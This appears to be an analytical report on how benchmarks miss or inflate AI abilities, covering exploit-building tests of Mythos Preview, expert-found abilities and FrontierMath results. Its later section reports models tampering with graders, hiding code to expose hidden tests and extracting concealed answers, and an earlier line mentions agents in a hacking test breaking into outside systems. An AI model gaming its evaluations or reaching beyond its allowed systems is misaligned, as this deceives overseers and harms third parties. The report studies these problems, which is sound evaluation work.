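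Even a five-tier test can stop distinguishing between models at its lowest tiers. Epoch AI reports a version of the OSS-Fuzz test in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, did so 80% of the time, so crashes alone now barely separate the two.

### Harder public benchmarks

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model in April. Earlier benchmarks typically stopped once a model had proved that a flaw existed, often by causing a crash. By late May, two academic benchmarks also tested whether a model could turn a flaw into a complete attack, which was the specialists' main concern. These benchmarks took their tasks from public records of old flaws, not from Anthropic's discoveries, but any developer could rerun them.

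#### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code and the official repair, and has 300 turns to build an attack with V8's standard defences switched on. In each turn, the model thinks once and uses one tool. Programs check for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice. The checks use random values that change between rounds, so a model can't pass by claiming success or copying an earlier answer.

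The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage at least once in three attempts without coaching. V8's sandbox confines the damage from a flaw to one region of memory.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained a foothold inside the sandbox | Reached beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
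| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

A benchmark that stopped at the first stage would have put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27. The difference becomes large only beyond the sandbox. The other models failed with widely varying amounts of the budget left, so they did not simply run out of turns.

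Lee and Brumley also tried coaching, in which the software sent the model reminders to submit its work, warnings when turns were running low, and prompts to continue if it stopped early. With coaching, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws, compared with 18 without it. Cheng and colleagues' figure of 21 out of 41 includes flaws from either version: 13 from both, five only without coaching and three only with it. The extra successes may be due as much to three more attempts as to the coaching.

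GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's Codex harness. In this test, the model mattered far more than the harness, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found for ordinary programming. Three attempts at all 41 flaws cost about $25,000 for Mythos Preview, so a test with this much headroom is expensive to repeat for every new version.

Even here, expert judgement added information that the score lacked. The publicly known exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that was almost perfectly reliable. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he had discussed the same plan with the author of an earlier exploit, and that they had dismissed it as too complex. The benchmark recorded only another success, so a specialist had to read the attempt to recognise the rejected plan.

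#### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more software with less detailed scoring. Its 898 tasks come from ordinary applications, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to build an exploit that retrieves a secret value. An AI judge then reads the record to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. The researchers ran the main test with standard defences off, and reran the successful tasks with them on.

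| Model | Successes with the intended flaw | Successes with any flaw | Intended-flaw successes that survived with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved more than ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, which supports Anthropic's claim of a leap over its earlier models. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was much smaller. GPT-5.5 came within 8% of it when any flaw counted, and did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. With defences on, Mythos Preview had more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.5.

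Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. Its score therefore reflects this tendency to give up as well as the limits of its ability.

Mythos Preview could also do more than the two-hour test showed. In a six-hour version, it kept finding exploits well past two hours, while Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 within 30 minutes. Each model had only one attempt per task in the main test. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can lead to a full exploit, so the highest possible score is probably around 580, which leaves plenty of room for better models.

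Both benchmarks depended on Anthropic for access to the model. Anthropic ran the Claude trials for ExploitBench and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. It also ran the ExploitGym trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and two of its researchers co-wrote the ExploitGym paper. Cheng and colleagues write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file.

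The judging also differed, since two AI judges scored most models' successes but only a Claude judge scored these two models'. In a check against human experts, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking.

Anthropic's updated benchmark for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, left less room for improvement. It used 12 real thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next-best model. The dollar total depends heavily on a few large thefts. Because Mythos Preview solved every task, the benchmark has no room to measure improvement in later models.

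### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, so its results don't depend on Anthropic's choice of software or scoring. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI described the puzzle results as continued improvement and the network results as significant improvement, another sign that longer tasks showed the differences between models more clearly.

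In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported in May that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts, the rise could easily be chance. Even a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

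These simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model was still making progress when the token budget ran out.

### How large the leap was

Sceptics replied that Anthropic had exaggerated, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had been released publicly without causing a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI addressed the dispute with its cyber index, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

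Epoch AI gives two explanations for the conflicting impressions. Some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Project Glasswing's partners received in April. Others relied on benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Much of the lead in the index comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's smart contracts. Because ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only in May, the lead would have been less clear in the same index on the day Anthropic announced the model.

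The index mostly measures exploit building, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, which exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered Project Glasswing up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the number of searches probably rose sharply too. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

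#### What smaller models could find

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested that possibility on two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. Fort works at AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding and fixing flaws. He isolated the relevant piece of code and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, with one model recovering the full reasoning and another recovering part of it.

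Someone had already found the right code for these models, which is a large part of the work. Their reports of flaws were also weak evidence. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. They detected the flaw every time, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. At those rates, a report multiplies the odds that the code is flawed by only 1.5. A model searching 1,000 sound functions would wrongly flag about 670 of them, although it might make this mistake less often on ordinary code than on code that had recently contained a flaw.

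Fort acknowledges that his experiments did not test whether small models could search a whole codebase or build a working exploit. He argues that a good system around the models can narrow the search and filter out false alarms. That is plausible for defenders, who mainly need to find and repair flaws, but it does not address the jump in exploit building.

Two other security companies obtained conflicting results with larger models. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each with a plain instruction to find the vulnerability in a file. None identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw from the whole file. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* used a workflow that divided the code into smaller parts. With this workflow, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also found the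 OpenBSD one, for less than $30 per file. Neither model fully identified the FFmpeg flaw.

Opus 4.6 therefore failed under one procedure and succeeded under another. This elicitation gap suggests that part of the apparent advance in finding flaws came from weak testing of earlier models. It does not show that Opus 4.6 would have made the discoveries unaided, because both companies already knew which software contained a serious flaw.

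#### The curl scan

Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a less impressive result on real software. He leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, few of them false alarms.

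Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools had, so he concluded that the excitement about it was "primarily marketing".

The order of the scans makes this comparison hard to interpret. As Stenberg acknowledges, the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs, so even a much better tool might have found little. The scan also relied on reading and rechecking the source code, whereas in Anthropic's searches the model also ran the program to test suspected flaws. Stenberg also notes that the result covers only one, unusually well-tested program. Still, the result counts against any claim that the model would find serious flaws almost everywhere.

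Companies in Project Glasswing were more positive. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Cloudflare saw a clear improvement in combining several flaws into a working exploit, which can prove that suspected flaws are real. These partners received free credits, so they are not neutral, but their reports fit the benchmark results.

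The advantage does not extend to every kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested for a common website flaw that lets one user reach another user's data. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws it found, although most of its reports were correct. An earlier Claude model found 69% more of the known flaws and was equally precise. Semgrep warns that Mythos ran in a product configured to look for many kinds of flaw and that its answers were graded by a different method, so the ranking may understate what the model can do.

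### Why the public benchmarks missed it

Saturation was the main cause, because most public benchmarks left little room for a model to score higher than its predecessors. Many also ended once the model caused a crash, so they did not test whether it could complete an attack. These two problems are hard to separate here, since adding the later stages of an attack both tests another skill and raises the maximum score.

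Missing tools were only a small factor. Mythos Preview showed the ability with a simple instruction and Anthropic's standard coding harness. A longer time limit mainly widened a lead that was already visible.

The model also succeeded often enough for a benchmark to reveal its ability, at least on suitable targets. On the ExploitBench flaws that it could exploit, it typically succeeded in two of three attempts. On Anthropic's much broader OSS-Fuzz test, it reached the top tier at only 1 entry point in 700. The tasks differ, since ExploitBench supplies a known flaw and its repair, but the contrast shows how specialists can help by choosing the tasks. Lee and Brumley detected the ability with 41 well-chosen flaws, while Anthropic needed thousands of less selective tasks.

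## Abilities found by users and specialists outside the test suites

Anthropic's staff found out what Mythos Preview could do before the public had access to it. Users and outside researchers found other abilities only by trying things that the standard tests did not include.

Arithmetic was an early case. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues added eight examples with written-out reasoning to the prompt. Google's PaLM model then solved 56.9% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised an OpenAI model's score on MultiArith, an easier set, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Both suites already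 contained suitable problems, so the low scores were false negatives caused by the prompts. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, and these models show the ability on the same suites without special wording.

In September 2023, users noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting, played chess well when they gave it the moves so far in standard notation. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher (2023) tested it against a chess program and estimated its rating at about 1,750, the level of a strong club player, although it sometimes made illegal moves. OpenAI's chat models played worse. A benchmark suite could easily have included whole games, since a computer can check every move, but it would also have needed that notation and that version of the model to find the ability. Google's Kaggle platform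 has since run chess contests between language models.

In April 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 model found that it could often work out where a photograph was taken. This ability is easy to measure with a fixed test, and GeoBench, one of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' collection, does so. An ability can also appear during a fixed test without affecting the result. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test broke into outside systems, but their scores could not reflect this.

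None of these cases allows a fair comparison between benchmark suites and free exploration, because nobody ran both on the same model and tasks. Mathematics comes closer, since evaluators have now tested the same models on fixed problems with known answers, on fixed lists of unsolved problems, and in less structured attempts.

### A benchmark that ran out of hard problems

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, when the three easier tiers no longer looked hard enough. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each spent weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program could check. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch had suggested that some problems might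 remain unsolved by AI for decades.

Epoch's Tier 4 problems lasted 14 months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 97.6% on them and solved the only one that no model had solved before. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Across all models and runs, AI has now solved every problem at least once.

After OpenAI reported more errors in the benchmark than expected, Epoch AI used two models to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones, which left 43.

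A single benchmark run can miss a good part of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch's own harness. The model solved six of 48 problems in each run, but only four were the same, so it solved eight in all and each run missed a quarter of them.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some of its problems and solutions, but the results for an earlier model don't suggest contamination. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not, which is the opposite of the pattern a leak should produce.

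The score also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. Models had solved three Tier 4 problems by the time of the launch, but their solutions relied on correct assumptions that they had not justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. An automatic grader gives both kinds of solution the same point, so it could not have detected the change that Pantone noticed.

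### Users who got there first

Once hard problems with known answers no longer challenged AI models, evaluators turned to problems that nobody has solved. Epoch built another suite, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from questions whose solution would be a concrete object, such as a graph or a formula, that a program can check.

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits two users outside Epoch, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, with getting the first solution to one of the benchmark's problems from GPT-5.4 Pro. Another user did the same shortly afterwards. Epoch then ran the problem in its own harness and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and a version of GPT-5.4 could each solve it at least some of the time. So the suite contained the task, and the standard harness was good enough to reveal the ability. The users may have contributed little more than the knowledge that this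 problem was worth further attempts, which was enough for Epoch to find the same ability in three other models.

A more famous discovery concerned a problem that a suite could have included. The Jacobian conjecture is about when polynomials can reverse a transformation built from other polynomials. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. Anyone with algebra software can check such a counterexample, so the problem would have suited a test like Epoch's. But to include it, someone would have had to guess that the conjecture was false and that a model could show it.

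Fable 5 also illustrates that a model's score on one mathematics test may be a poor predictor of its score on another. It scored 90.2% on Tier 4 but solved none of the problems on a list of open problems that Epoch tested a few weeks after Alpöge's announcement.

### The same model in fixed and looser runs

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes that list. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions of very uneven difficulty, which Bloom catalogues online. Bloom had previously criticised people who used the whole catalogue as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For the new test, he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, including only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

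Each model had to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It could use calculation software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

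Epoch then gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Including the original run, it solved five.

| Conjecture | Fixed run | All attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 (disproved) | Solved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 (proved) | Solved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 (disproved) | Solved, but over budget | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
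| No. 548 (proved) | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 (proved) | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Not solved | 0 of 172 | – |

In the fixed run, Astra solved the two conjectures that it could solve every time, but none of the three that it solved only sometimes. Having a single attempt may have contributed, since a model that succeeds one time in three will usually fail a test it takes once. But the budget alone could explain the failures, because every solution to those three cost more than $300. The data don't show how often Astra would solve them with many attempts at the lower spending limit.

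On a first reading, the six disproofs of number 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of number 126 also contain three, so the reliable successes did not come from repeating one lucky idea.

The missed results were also important. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős suspected that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must exceed some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The score for the fixed run leaves out this result, although it settled what is probably Erdős's longest-standing open problem.

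Epoch later excluded the Astra solution that cost $405 because it exceeded the $300 budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had metered the run at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. This gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget. Excluding the solution is reasonable, but it can't recreate the planned run. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown that it was at the limit.

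Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the fixed run at roughly $20,000 and the cost of all attempts at more than $220,000. Astra solved two conjectures in the fixed run and five across all attempts. Most of the money went on the 56 conjectures that Astra attempted at least twice and never solved. Astra may still be able to solve some of these, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture would fail three attempts in a row 30% of the time.

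The extra attempts used the same problems, so they show what a larger budget and repetition can add to the results on a fixed list, but not what a mathematician could have got from Astra by suggesting a lemma or switching to a related question.

Requiring a Lean proof probably also hides some ability. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, its argument was 18 pages long. The later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model that found such an argument during the Erdős test would probably have run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

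### Fixed problems with human referees

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this difficulty by having people grade ordinary written proofs. Its problems come from the contributors' own research. The contributors have solved them but not published the solutions, so every problem is solvable and a model should not have seen the answer. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first round and found correctness hard to establish without expert review.

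In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty referees assessed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them, and two or three referees read each one. The referees judged novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

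That figure pools four systems, so no single system necessarily solved seven. It is also consistent with Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems, because First Proof's problems have short proofs that somebody has already found, while nobody knows how long a proof of an open conjecture would be. Because people grade the answers, First Proof can include problems that would be impractical to write in Lean, but the organisers have to reassemble the referees for every new system.

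### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, including solutions to some open problems and partial progress on others. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had expanded its tests on open problems after the model's performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated, as happened to Anthropic with its hacking benchmarks. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the published results into 372 families. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

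This was less exploratory than the word "discovery" suggests. Applying a fixed procedure to 4,000 problems is close to running a very large benchmark, except that OpenAI did not publish the full list of tasks. The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, is not a success rate, because one family can contain several results and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are those that the company judged significant enough to publish. Some of the proofs will also turn out to be wrong.

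Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first corrections. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the three withdrawn papers shared a sign error, and OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs or clarify conditions. The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs.

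About 42% of the main results have Lean versions. For the rest, readers depend on mathematicians with time to check them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the unchecked proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes other mathematicians who found some of the writing very poor. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group on how to release the papers. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

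A Lean proof is strong evidence, but only for the statement written in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said that its models might have produced two different proofs. If so, the computer has checked only the Lean proof, and people still have to check the one in the paper.

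The list that Bloom chose in August allows a rough outside check on the October release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts. OpenAI's model had therefore solved at most a quarter of a list that its developers did not choose, which is still far more than Astra solved. Part of the difference may be due to the testing, but the manuscripts came from another model, so the difference cannot be treated as an elicitation gap for Astra. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's 4,000 problems included all 68.

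### The attempts that nobody counts

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. They also tend to leave out what the attempts cost, how much a human guided the model, and how much of the solution already existed in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom, who cite the lecture, add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

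Astra's two successful attempts in Epoch's fixed run cost $465 together, or about $230 per solution. When Adamczewski and Bloom include the 66 attempts that did not count as solutions, the expected cost rises to roughly $10,000. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, each a solution to a long-standing problem or substantial progress on one. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the announcement as saying that the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total. That is $200 per result, close to the figure for Epoch's run without the failures. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them.

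Novelty can be just as hard to judge from an announcement. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had initially said that no one had made progress on the main result in these problems for at least a decade. Some other claims of solved problems have been mistaken.

The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI disclosed the approximate number of problems it had tried. Sutherland wants it to also publish the thousands that the model failed to solve. With that list, other researchers could compare the failures with the successes and run later models on both. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions it answered, because those questions are very specific or contradict what experts believed. If so, OpenAI would also need to explain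 how the model chose them, because a model that picks its own problems may pick ones it can solve. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

A checked proof or a chess game with legal moves still shows that the ability exists, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's autonomous contributions to mathematics an "existence proof". But without a record of failures, it is hard to judge expert probing as a method. In the earlier example, an expert needed about a 19% chance of choosing a relevant task to beat the 20-attempt suite. A list of discoveries can't provide an estimate of that chance, because it omits everyone who looked in the wrong place.

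The number of people looking also affects how many abilities are found. At the rate in that example, one success per 100,000 tries, a million users who each made one unusual request would make about ten discoveries, which might become well known, while ten specialists who each made 100 such requests would probably find nothing. Specialists presumably choose better requests than ordinary users, but measuring how much better would require a log of every probe, including those that failed.

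## Where benchmarks report more ability than experts and trials find

Most of the errors described so far are false negatives, in which a test missed something a model could do. A benchmark can also indicate an ability that a model lacks. Sometimes the score is wrong because the model had memorized the answer or exploited a flaw in the grading program. In other cases the model did solve the tasks, and the mistake is assuming that it can also do the larger job they represent.

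### Memorised answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it solves the task if its fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with obvious flaws.

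The engineers who first screened the benchmark missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not ask for.

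These faults lower scores by rejecting correct work. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest repair could pass any of those tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

A model can pass a faulty test if it remembers the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the leading score had gained in the previous six months. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 the model remembered, or how much memory helped on ordinary tasks, so nobody can simply subtract the effect from the score.

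OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced the repair or exact wording of some tasks. Gemini reproduced one task's description and repair from the task's identifier alone. This is good evidence that the models saw those tasks in training, but weaker evidence about their ability, since a model might have been able to write a repair without having seen it.

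OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

### Passing without solving

A model can score well without remembering answers if it can interfere with the grading. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit eight widely used benchmarks for AI agents. Without solving a single task, it scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer. The researchers blame the benchmarks' designers for failing to isolate the agent from the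 system that scores it.

The Berkeley team designed its agent to cheat, so the result shows how far a score could be inflated but is little evidence of how far published scores are inflated. Models also sometimes cheat without being designed to. According to Buntz, METR found in 2025 that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with grading programs and used similar tricks. On certain research-engineering tasks where the model could see the scoring function, such cheating occurred in every attempt.

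By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make a time-horizon estimate unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

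| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

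METR usually counts cheating as failure. This keeps undeserved successes out of the score if METR catches all the cheating, but it can also produce false negatives, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without it. Discarding the attempts instead left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would fix both problems.

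METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

### Research that the original authors rejected

Even an accurate score on part of a job can mislead people about the whole job. AI agents have beaten human experts at several parts of AI research that a program can grade, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could also do research in which nobody has decided in advance what to measure.

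An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each of two research questions, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the data given to a model that analyses tables. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

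They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that, after a few signals inside the model failed, the agent had concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The experts had underestimated them on this point. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

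The agents' judgement was much worse. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Copies of the model acting as reviewers never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

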